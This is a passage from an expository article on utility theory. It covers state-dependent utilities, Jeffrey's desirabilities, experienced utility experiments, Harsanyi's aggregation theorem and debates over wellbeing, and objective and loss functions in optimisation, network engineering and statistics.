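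### Utilities that vary with the state

All these methods assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, the same choices fit many different combinations of beliefs and utilities. Here are two descriptions of the person choosing a holiday:

| | Probability of rain | Mountains, lake and home in rain | Probability of sun | Mountains, lake and home in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
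| First description | 1/2 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 1/2 | 1, 0.8, 0 |
| Second description | 2/3 | 0.75, 0.6, 0 | 1/3 | 1.5, 1.2, 0 |

The second description makes rain likelier, but multiplies every utility by 3/4 in rain and by 3/2 in sun. Take the plan "the lake if it rains, the mountains if it is sunny". The first description gives it an expected utility of

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1 = 0.9,

and the second gives it

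⅔ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.9.

Every other plan also has the same value under both, because 2/3 × 3/4 and 1/3 × 3/2 are both 1/2. Her choices among such plans therefore could not reveal whether she thinks rain is more likely than sun or cares less about her holiday when it rains.

Baccelli (2021) gives the general rule in *Expected Utility in 3D*. If p fits her choices, so does any other probability function q that gives every state a positive probability, provided that we multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). We could therefore attribute the same beliefs to everyone whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms and explain all their disagreements by differences in utility. The axioms prevent rain from reversing her ranking of the holidays, but they allow this rescaling because multiplying utilities by a positive number preserves their order. Adding axioms about choices between acts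 would not settle which description is right, since both predict the same choices. The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only among representations in which utility does not vary with the state.

Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971. His example was a man who loves his wife and thinks she has an even chance of surviving an operation. The man would rather win $100 if she lives than if a coin lands heads, because money would mean less to him without her. If it would matter half as much to him after her death, an observer who assumes it matters equally in both cases will conclude that he puts her chances at two thirds.

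Baccelli concludes that the holidaymaker's choices essentially identify her desires but not her beliefs. In both descriptions of her, and in either weather, the lake's utility is 80% of the way from that of home to that of the mountains. But her choices don't even show which states she considers impossible. If she never cares what a plan gives her in the event of an earthquake, she may be certain that there won't be one, or she may think that all holidays would then be equally worthless. Anscombe and Aumann's method has the same weakness, because matching a bet on rain with a 50% ticket shows a belief of ½ only if the mountains are as good in the rain as they are on average.

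### Outcomes that must fit every state

Savage's remedy was to describe outcomes more fully. In another of his examples, a person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and which is better depends on whether the picnic is near water. Savage replied that the outcome is "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on a hot beach with a useless racket, rather than owning the suit. Once the description of an outcome includes everything that matters to her, the outcome's value should not depend on anything else about the state.

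The theorem also requires preferences over acts that pair any outcome with any state, and fuller descriptions make more of these pairs impossible. Savage derives the ranking of outcomes from preferences over constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that a constant act for the six-egg omelette would have to produce it even from five good eggs and a rotten one. One could replace the omelette with a sum of money of equal value, but they object that the theory was attractive mainly because it did not have to reduce everything to money.

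This is the main objection to Savage's framework. Gaifman and Liu reply that problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes need only two constant acts, one better than the other. The agent's preferences among bets with these two acts as prizes determine her probabilities. For any act she ranks between the two, there is some event E such that getting the better constant act if E occurs, and the worse one otherwise, is as good as the act. The probability of E serves as the act's utility, so she doesn't have to imagine making a good omelette from a rotten egg. Each of the two constant acts must still have the same value in every state, so the reply does not remove the ambiguity between belief and utility.

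The framework also requires that acts not affect the probabilities of the states. *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker who is deciding whether to quit. Smoking changes how long she is likely to live, so the possible lengths of her life cannot serve as the states. Savage would need states that smoking does not influence, such as the ways her body might react to it. To choose them, we must already know some of the beliefs that the theory was supposed to derive from her preferences.

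### Jeffrey's desirabilities

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids these restrictions by assigning both probabilities and utilities to propositions, meaning things that can be true or false. "It rains", "I go to the lake" and "I go to the lake and it rains" are all in the domain. An act is simply a proposition that the person can make true. Jeffrey called a proposition's utility its desirability. If p₁, …, pₙ are the different ways in which p could be true, then

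Des(p) = P(p₁ | p)·Des(p₁) + … + P(pₙ | p)·Des(pₙ),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p.

Suppose the person choosing a holiday thinks that she has a ¾ chance of sun if she goes to the lake and a ½ chance if she goes to the mountains. On a scale with home at 0, the lake has a desirability of 1 in sun and 0.2 in rain, and the mountains have 1.2 in sun and 0.8 in rain. Then

Des(lake) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.8,

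Des(mountains) = ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1.

"Sun on my holiday" could not be one of Savage's states, because its probability depends on where she goes. He would need states that specify the weather in both places. Jeffrey can also leave the descriptions incomplete. The value of 1 for the lake in sun might be an average over whether a friend comes along, and we can divide the proposition further whenever that matters. She also doesn't have to rank impossible combinations, since the domain includes only propositions to which she gives a positive probability. Jeffrey's function covers both outcomes and acts, whereas Savage needs a separate calculation for acts.

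The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in 1966. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, the theorem requires the agent's preferences to satisfy two conditions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" ranks between them, or level with both if she is indifferent between them. Impartiality allows comparisons of probability. Suppose p and q are equally good, r is better, and no two of them can be true together. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally likely, since otherwise one combination would offer a better chance of r. She must therefore also be indifferent between the combinations when any other such proposition replaces r. Jeffrey admitted that the impartiality axiom "is there because we need it". The theorem also requires that every proposition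 can be divided into narrower ones, for example by adding how a coin lands.

The resulting numbers are less unique than Savage's. Suppose she has not yet decided where to go, and take two sets of probabilities and desirabilities for her three options:

| Proposition | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
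| Lake or mountains | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Lake | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mountains or home | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lake or home | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Home | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both sets obey Jeffrey's formula and give the same ranking. But in the first she thinks she is four times as likely to go to the mountains as to stay at home, and in the second she thinks the two are equally likely. The lake's desirability moves from 0.8 to 0.5, while those of home and the mountains stay the same. No positive affine transformation could change only the lake's value, so ratios of differences are no longer meaningful.

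The permitted changes have the form

P′ = P × (c·Des + d) and Des′ = (a·Des + b)/(c·Des + d),

where ad − bc is positive, c·Des + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities add up to 1. In the table, a is 0.625, b is 0, c is −1.875 and d is 2.5. These changes preserve the formula because the new probability, and the new probability times the new desirability, are both fixed combinations of P and P·Des, which simply add up when we join propositions that exclude each other. The values in the table work only if every desirability on the first scale is below 4/3. If her desirabilities had no limit in either direction, c would have to be 0, which would leave only the usual affine changes to desirability and none to probability.

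This is the main objection to Jeffrey's theory for anyone who wants to derive beliefs from preferences alone, and *Decision Theory* suggests it may be one reason why economists have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce replied that we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine beliefs uniquely. If we also use the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, we can reject the second set of numbers once she says she is more likely to go to the mountains than to stay at home. With enough such judgements, the probabilities become unique and desirability becomes cardinal again. Richard Bradley obtained the same result by adding conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, I go to the lake", to the domain.

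Another dispute concerns the probabilities that Jeffrey gives to a person's own acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that someone who is still deciding what to do should not assign them. According to *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020), Joyce and Włodek Rabinowicz argue that such probabilities are meaningful and that people often need them to deliberate.

Jeffrey's formula also treats an act as good if it is merely a sign of something good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the person to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If her prediction is 90% likely to be right whatever the person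 chooses, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility, taking only the closed box has a desirability of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both has 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. Under Savage's formula the prediction is a state that the choice cannot change, so taking both boxes is better by 1,000 however probable each prediction is. Defenders of Jeffrey's rule answer that people who take one box usually leave richer. Causal decision theorists side with Savage. They keep the utilities of the outcomes but weight them by how likely the act is to bring them about, ignoring what the act merely indicates.

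## Utility as a person's wellbeing

A person can prefer something that is worse for her, so a function that represents her preferences may not measure her wellbeing. Many moral philosophers, and economists who evaluate taxes and other policies, still use "utility" to mean wellbeing.

Jeremy Bentham's account of wellbeing was hedonism, which Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, defines as the view that a person's wellbeing is the preponderance of pleasure over pain in her life. Bentham seems to have assumed that pleasures and pains were quantities that one could add, subtract and compare between people. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would record the intensity of a person's pleasure at every moment as a curve. Her happiness over any period would be the area under the curve.

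### Experienced utility and decision utility

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) revived this idea under the name "experienced utility", which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They contrasted it with decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

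Their basic measure is instant utility, the pleasantness of a single moment, which people can report as it happens. To get from moments to the total utility of a longer experience, Kahneman and his co-authors assume three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Raising the instant utility of any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

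They prove that total utility then ranks experiences as Edgeworth's area would, though we may first have to transform the instant utilities by a non-decreasing function that gives neutral moments a value of 0. The transformed values form a ratio scale, on which only the unit is arbitrary. If differences in instant utility are already meaningful, a further axiom lets us add up the instant utilities without transforming them.

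The third axiom would fail if it were applied to holidays or activities, because a person may enjoy an afternoon with a book more after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the morning's effect already shows up in the instant utility of the afternoon, so the axiom is reasonable for the feelings that activities produce.

Suppose the person with three holidays spends a week on each and reports her enjoyment daily, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Her average is 4 at home, 8 at the lake and 6 in the mountains. If these numbers can be added, the lake has twice the experienced utility of home. Such a ratio would be meaningless for von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, because their zero is arbitrary. The lake also has more experienced utility than the mountains, although she prefers the mountains. Because the two scales rank the holidays differently,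 no increasing transformation can convert one into the other.

### Experiments on memory and choice

One reason for such a disagreement is that people choose by what they remember. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this with 32 male students in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. The experimenters then asked the students, who expected a third trial, which of the first two they would rather repeat.

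The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one and half a minute more, but 22 of the 32 students chose it. Of the 21 whose reported discomfort fell clearly as the water warmed, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. In a repetition of the experiment without moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial. Some students may have misjudged the times. In the main experiment, six thought the long trial was shorter, and nine reported no difference. But students' choices correlated only weakly with their judgements of duration (0.16) and strongly with their judgements of overall discomfort (0.80).

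The experimenters explain this by the peak-end rule, according to which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense and final moments, and largely neglect how long it lasted. When people see hypothetical records of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always choose the short one.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same thing on 682 patients at a Toronto hospital. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but less painful than most of the procedure. The results were:

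| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort of the whole procedure (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in final pain and in memory were statistically significant. The difference in return rates became significant (p = 0.038) only after an adjustment for patients' medical histories and test results. The trial supports the peak-end rule less clearly than the cold-water study does. Remembered discomfort correlated more closely with average pain (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the last minutes (0.33). Its correlation with duration was only 0.10.

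The rule could explain the holidaymaker's preference if her weeks went like this:

| | Enjoyment on each day | Average | Average of the best day and the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lake | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mountains | 3, 5, 10, 5, 4, 6, 9 | 6 | 9.5 |

The last column, unlike the one before it, matches her preferences. This example is only an illustration, because the experiments involved short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and people were passive during them.

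If utility means experienced utility, evidence can therefore refute the claim that people maximise their utility. But if it means decision utility, a student who chooses the long trial gets more utility from it by definition. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored using experienced utility to evaluate economic policies, partly because people also mispredict their feelings, for example by underestimating how far they will adapt to new circumstances.

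### Wellbeing beyond feelings

Kahneman and his co-authors apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard, and they do not claim that pleasure is all that matters. The economist John Harsanyi thought this standard leaves out much of what people want. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he argues that nobody wants to live in a fool's paradise. We want to have love and success, not merely to believe we have them, even if we could never tell the difference. He also cites Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment. David Friedman, in *Utility: Part I*, gives the example of someone who would rather have several months' warning of her death than die unexpectedly. The warning would make those months unhappy, but she could finish her work and provide for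 her family.

Harsanyi instead defined a person's utility by her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. A man with pneumonia may prefer an ineffective medicine because he thinks it is the best one, but his informed preference is for the medicine that works.

On this view, it is good for a person to get what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. Broome illustrates the difference with a parent who wants her children to prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, but she feels nothing. One may doubt that their success makes her own life go better. Harsanyi mentions that the philosophers Derek Parfit, James Griffin and Thomas Scanlon would count only preferences about conditions that significantly affect the person's own life.

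The two theories can rank the holidays differently. If she prefers the mountains only because she has forgotten the dull days, the lake can be better for her on both theories. But if she remembers the week accurately and still prefers the mountains because climbing them matters to her, the mountains are better for her on Harsanyi's theory, even though the lake is still better on Bentham's.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

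Economists often write the value of a state of affairs as a social welfare function, W(u₁, …, uₙ), where uᵢ is the utility of person i. They call the function utilitarian if it is the sum of these utilities. As Broome points out, "utility" here has to mean wellbeing, since utilitarianism is a view about the sum of people's wellbeing. In consumer theory and game theory, utility need only represent preferences.

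Broome thinks this ambiguity is particularly harmful when the utilities are vNM utilities. Suppose a person always prefers what is better for her. Her vNM utility, u, and her wellbeing, w, must then rank outcomes in the same order, but the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes could still vary between the two scales. Bernoulli's hypothesis, as Broome calls it, is that u = aw + b for some constants a > 0 and b, which means that vNM utility measures wellbeing cardinally.

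If the hypothesis is true, the average of u is a times the average of w, plus b, so the prospect with the highest average wellbeing is always the best for her. This implies risk neutrality about wellbeing, meaning that one extra unit for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two extra units or none. Broome finds this implausible, because the certain benefit might well be better.

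The holidaymaker is indifferent between the lake and an 80% chance of the mountains with a 20% chance of home. Suppose that she prefers whatever is better for her, and set aside the enjoyment scores, which rank the lake first. According to Bernoulli's hypothesis, the lake must give her 80% of the gain in wellbeing that the mountains would. But she could have the same preferences if the lake gave her only half of the mountains' gain and risk were bad for her, because the gamble would then have to offer more wellbeing on average to make up for the risk.

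Daniel Bernoulli seems to have assumed the hypothesis without argument. He used the Latin word *emolumentum*, which his translator rendered as "utility" but Broome would translate as "benefit" or "wellbeing". Harsanyi defended the hypothesis partly by arguing in 1975 that the vNM function indicates how much subjective importance a person gives to her goals because, "as its name shows, it is a utility function". Broome replies that Harsanyi confuses a technical term with ordinary English and ignores Arrow's argument about rescaling the function.

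### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarians had long taken it for granted that one should add up people's wellbeing. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes that Bentham never justified the addition and that John Stuart Mill barely stated it (Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that seemed to supply the missing argument. It concerns a fixed group of people and prospects with known probabilities. Harsanyi stated it in terms of preferences, but Broome prefers to state it in terms of what is better. It has three premises:

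1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for a given person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall also satisfies these axioms.
3. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall.

It follows that a function V ranks prospects by their overall goodness, where

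V(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

and each uᵢ is a vNM utility function for what is better for person i. The main steps of a proof are short:

1. The first two premises give us a vNM utility function for each person and another, V, for overall goodness.
2. If two prospects give each person the same expected utility, they are equally good for everybody and, by the third premise, equally good overall. V therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
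3. A coin toss between two prospects gives each person an expected utility halfway between those of the two prospects, and V is halfway between its two values as well. The same holds in proportion for a biased coin. V must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant.
4. The third premise lets us choose positive weights. Multiplying each person's utilities by her weight only changes their unit, and dropping the constant changes no ranking, so we are left with a plain sum.

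Harsanyi concluded that utilitarianism was true. If Bernoulli's hypothesis holds for everybody, each uᵢ in the sum measures that person's wellbeing, up to the choice of zero and unit. If everybody's wellbeing is measured in the same unit, the best state of affairs is the one with the most total wellbeing.

If Bernoulli's hypothesis is false, the theorem holds but this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that each person's vNM utility is the square root of her wellbeing. A state of affairs in which one person has a wellbeing of 9 and another has 1 is then exactly as good as one in which both have 4, since

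√9 + √1 = √4 + √4 = 4.

The second has less total wellbeing (8 instead of 10) but makes up for it by distributing wellbeing equally. All three premises hold, and overall goodness is a sum of vNM utilities but not of wellbeing.

In this example, a guaranteed wellbeing of 4 is also exactly as good for one person as an even chance of 9 or 1. It is worth giving up one unit of average wellbeing to avoid either the inequality or the risk. Broome calls this match surprising, because inequality between people, unlike a risk to one person, raises questions of fairness.

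### The Sen–Weymark objection and Broome's defence

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that vNM utilities are important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that welfare need not mean vNM utility. Harsanyi replied that anyone who ranked policies by a sum of vNM utilities and refused to call them welfare was carrying out a "cumbersome camouflage operation". This does not answer the objection, because if 9, 4 and 1 are the actual amounts of wellbeing, the square-root example is not utilitarianism in disguise. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012), first published in 1991, developed Sen's argument, which Greaves describes as the dominant view.

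Broome offers Harsanyi a better defence, based on what it means for one amount of wellbeing to be larger than another. Plausibly, it means that the larger amount counts for more when we weigh the two against each other, as we do when we judge gambles. If the lake for certain is better for her than an even chance of the mountains or home, the possible loss (home instead of the lake) counts for more than the possible gain (the mountains instead of the lake). Differences in vNM utility measure how much each counts, which for her is 0.8 for the loss and 0.2 for the gain.

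By itself this argument is weak, since the gamble might be worse only because risk is bad. Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it by showing that the same numbers also determine how much her gains and losses count against other people's. If sending her from home to the lake counts for four times as much as sending her from the lake to the mountains, both in her own gambles and in comparisons with benefits to others, it is natural to call the first benefit four times as large. Mathias Risse made a similar proposal. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that Risse rightly points to a feature of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark himself had ignored, but still finds the proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

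Prioritarians reject the defence. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it is, so that overall goodness is

f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

for some strictly concave function f, such as the square root. Broome regards Harsanyi's theorem as the best argument for their view, since it implies that each person's contribution to overall goodness is independent of how well off the others are. But they need a measure of wellbeing other than how much it counts. If they measure it by vNM utility, the theorem turns their formula back into a plain sum.

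They can also reject one of the premises, as Peter Diamond did with the second in 1967. Suppose two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have. Giving it to either would be equally good, so the axioms of expected utility imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to one of them. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both a fair chance. David McCarthy developed a version of prioritarianism that also drops this premise and gives priority to people whose prospects are poor.

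Włodek Rabinowicz dropped the third premise instead. On his view, risk to wellbeing can be neutral for the person and still bad overall. For example, an even chance of a wellbeing of 9 or 0 is better for a person than 4 for certain, because the average is 4.5. But if overall goodness is the average square root of her wellbeing, the gamble is worse overall (1.5 against 2), even if it affects nobody else.

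Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about what "wellbeing" means. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. She suggests that, before decision theory, the meaning of "wellbeing" similarly gave levels of wellbeing a fairly definite order but no definite scale. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose the vNM scale, and his theorem supports utilitarianism on that scale.

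In the square-root example, Harsanyi's followers would replace 9, 4 and 1 with 3, 2 and 1 and call the ranking of distributions utilitarian. Prioritarians would keep the original numbers and call the same ranking prioritarian. If nothing independent of gambles determines which numbers are right, the two sides disagree only about what to call the ranking.

Greaves considers three other ways to fix a scale. Hedonists could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or use some quantity in the brain that happiness depends on. The third way is to find parts of a life whose contributions to wellbeing add up. She doubts that goods such as health and education add up in this way, but in the theorem about experienced utility, the moments of an experience do. The theorem gives a scale that doesn't depend on gambles. A hedonist who accepts its axioms can therefore ask whether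 vNM utility matches that scale, and the answer doesn't depend only on how the words are defined.

### Comparing different people's wellbeing

A sum over people also requires a common unit. Suppose there is one place in the mountains and one at the lake, for the holidaymaker and her neighbour. The lake's vNM utility is 0.8 for her and 0.3 for him, with home at 0 and the mountains at 1 for both. The total is higher if he goes to the mountains:

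| | Total | Total after multiplying her utilities by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the mountains, he goes to the lake | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 10 + 0.3 = 10.3 |
| He goes to the mountains, she goes to the lake | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

Multiplying her utilities by 10 reverses the result without changing either person's preferences, so those preferences are not enough to determine whether the mountains would benefit her more than him.

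Harsanyi's theorem does not provide the missing unit. If we counted her wellbeing twice and his once, the resulting ranking would still satisfy all three premises. The second premise assumes a ranking of what is better overall, and that ranking already determines how much each person's gains count. So Weymark and Greaves say that, even if we grant Bernoulli's hypothesis, the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism. To get equal weights, we must assume impartiality and a way of comparing different people's wellbeing.

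Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou argued that utilitarians should favour equal incomes because each extra pound benefits a person less as she gets richer, and so does more good in the hands of the poor. Broome objects that diminishing benefits to one person don't show how much she benefits compared with someone else. The argument also has to assume that wealth affects everyone's wellbeing in the same way. Edgeworth thought that some people were more "susceptible" to the benefits of wealth than others, in which case maximising total wellbeing could mean giving those people more money.

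Many economists concluded that comparisons of wellbeing between people had no basis, and gave up utilitarianism. They kept only the Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the original. This principle rarely settles whether a policy is an improvement, because most policies have losers.

Measuring experience might allow comparisons between people without using preferences. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the neutral point, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, is the same for everyone, and that pleasure and pain respond to stimuli in similar ways in different people. In an earlier colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of patients' overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own, which is some evidence of a common scale. But a patient who expresses pain freely may also report higher numbers, so the agreement doesn't prove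 that two patients who both report an 8 feel the same.

Harsanyi tried to derive comparisons of wellbeing between people from what philosophers call extended preferences. These are preferences about which person to be, such as Antony or Cleopatra, with that person's circumstances, tastes and character. In 1953, Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming each member of a society. If her extended preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, her own vNM function puts all those lives on one scale, and she prefers the society with the highest average utility on that scale.

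That scale belongs to the observer, and another observer might have a different one. Harsanyi admitted that people cannot fully set aside their own attitudes when they compare lives, but he expected that careful observers would usually reach similar conclusions. If they don't, we need a rule for combining their extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that such rules face a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend giving up the condition that the combined ranking of two lives depends only on how people rank those two.

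## Objective functions and loss functions

Utilitarians look for the state of affairs with the most total wellbeing. This is an optimisation problem, and the mathematics would be the same even if nobody cared about the quantity being maximised. Engineers and statisticians routinely solve such problems, and some call that quantity "utility".

### Optimisation without preferences

An optimisation problem has three parts. The variables are the quantities to choose, the feasible set contains the values they may take, and the objective function assigns a number to each of those values. A solution is a member of the feasible set with the largest number, or the smallest in a minimisation problem. (Minimising f is the same as maximising −f.) *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses routing problems as examples. In these, the variables describe a route, the feasible set contains every route from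 the start to the destination, and the objective is the total cost of travelling along the route.

There is no agent in this definition. A hanging chain settles into the shape with the least potential energy, but this doesn't mean that it prefers that shape. Even when the problem concerns a person, the objective need not represent her preferences. Suppose a travel website selects the cheapest of three holidays for a customer, and a week costs nothing at home, €600 at the lake and €900 in the mountains. The objective is the price, so the solution is home, even though she likes it least. In consumer theory, the objective does represent the person's preferences.

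Any rule that assigns a number to each feasible value is an objective function, so its existence does not depend on conditions like completeness or transitivity. The optimisation problem may still have no solution. For example, 1/x has no minimum over the positive numbers, because increasing x always makes it smaller. A solution always exists when the objective is continuous and the feasible set is closed and bounded.

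### Transformations, algorithms and averages

An increasing transformation of the objective doesn't change the solution, because it keeps the objective's values in the same order. But computers solve most large problems by searching step by step, and the path of the search can depend on the values themselves as well as their order.

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly subtracts from x the slope of the objective times a fixed step size. Suppose the objective is (x − 3)², which is smallest at x = 3, and the method starts at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so the first step goes to 0.6. Each later step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. The function exp((x − 3)²) has its minimum at the same point, but its slope at 0 is −6e⁹, or about −48,600. The first step therefore overshoots to about 4,860, where the slope is too large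 for a computer's standard number format.

| Objective | First step of gradient descent | First step of Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| (x − 3)² | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10(x − 3)² | 6 | 3 |
| exp((x − 3)²) | about 4,860 | 0.16 |

Even a change of unit can affect the path of gradient descent. With 10(x − 3)², it alternates between 0 and 6 indefinitely unless we reduce the step size. Newton's method subtracts the slope divided by the second derivative from the current point. A constant factor cancels in that ratio, as it does in the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion, but other increasing transformations can still change the path. A search that only compares the objective's values at different points would follow the same path for all three functions.

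When the objective is an average, transforming the numbers before averaging them can also change the solution. Suppose we want a single guess for the data 0, 0 and 9. We can measure the error of a guess by its distance from the true value or by the square of that distance. Each measure is an increasing function of the other, so they always agree on which of two guesses is closer to a single data point. Their averages disagree:

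| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 27 | 3 |
| 3 (the mean) | 18 | 4 |

The mean minimises the average squared error, and a median minimises the average absolute error. Squaring absolute errors keeps their order but can change which estimate minimises the average. Similarly, in the earlier example of von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility, squaring the utilities of the holidays kept their order but reversed a choice between raffles.

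### Utilities that engineers choose

Computers sending data over the internet share the capacity of its links. In *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, Kelly gives each user a utility that is an increasing and strictly concave function of their data rate. The problem is then to maximise the sum of the utilities without exceeding the capacity of any link.

Suppose there are two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One long connection uses both, and each link also carries a short connection of its own. If the long connection gets x, each short one can have 1 − x. Princeton University's *TCP Congestion Control*, a set of lecture slides, presents a family of utility functions for such problems, x^(1−α)/(1 − α), with ln x for α = 1. Different values of α give different allocations:

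| α | Utility of rate x | Long connection | Each short connection | Type of allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 | 1 | Greatest total rate |
| 1 | ln x | 0.33 | 0.67 | Proportionally fair |
| 2 | −1/x | 0.41 | 0.59 | Harmonic-mean fair |
| Towards infinity | | 0.5 | 0.5 | Max-min fair |

An allocation is proportionally fair if the users' percentage changes in moving to any other feasible allocation add up to zero or less. For example, moving from the second row to equal shares gives the long connection 50% more and each short one 25% less. Max-min fairness gives as much as possible to whoever has least.

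An engineer who wants one of these allocations can choose the utility function that produces it, without asking how much anyone enjoys a faster connection. The functions x, ln x and −1/x are increasing transformations of one another, so they all represent the same preference for more speed. They give different allocations because the objective adds up the users' utilities. Multiplying one user's utility by a constant would also change the result, because it changes her weight in the sum. A network engineer can choose these weights directly, whereas Harsanyi needed a way to compare different people's wellbeing before he could set them.

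Harks (2008) uses both kinds of utility in one system. Each user's application has a utility function, which need not be concave. To share these utilities fairly, Harks transforms them into strictly concave "second order utilities" and maximises the sum of those.

The same mathematics can describe a network that nobody designed to maximise anything. In a common type of scheme, each sender raises its rate steadily and cuts it by a fixed proportion when it detects congestion. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) studies generalisations of such schemes and proves that they settle at a proportionally fair optimum. The proof uses the network's "implicit objective function", which keeps improving as the rates adjust, although no device has to calculate it. The Princeton slides similarly match existing versions of TCP, the internet's main protocol for controlling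 data rates, to utility functions, with TCP Vegas corresponding to logarithms and TCP Tahoe to arctangents.

### Loss as the cost of a decision

Statisticians usually minimise a loss. O'Reilly's *Decision functions* traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, Pierre-Simon Laplace and Carl Friedrich Gauss. When an astronomer combines several measurements into one estimate, Laplace took the loss from an error to be its size, and Gauss took it to be its square. In 1887 Edgeworth connected this work with utility. He wrote that Laplace and Gauss were looking less for the value most likely to be right than for "that which may most advantageously be assigned", given how often errors occur and how serious they are.

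The statistician Abraham Wald turned the idea into a general theory between 1939 and 1950. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes its history, and credits William Gosset, who published as "Student", with having had the idea of a loss function earlier. In Wald's theory, a statistician has to choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. A loss function L(s, a) gives the cost of action a when s is the true state, so its domain consists of pairs of states and actions. An experiment provides data, and a decision function assigns an action to every possible result. The risk of a decision function in state s is its average loss over the results that the experiment might produce in that state. ("Risk" here means an average cost, and not how widely the costs vary.)

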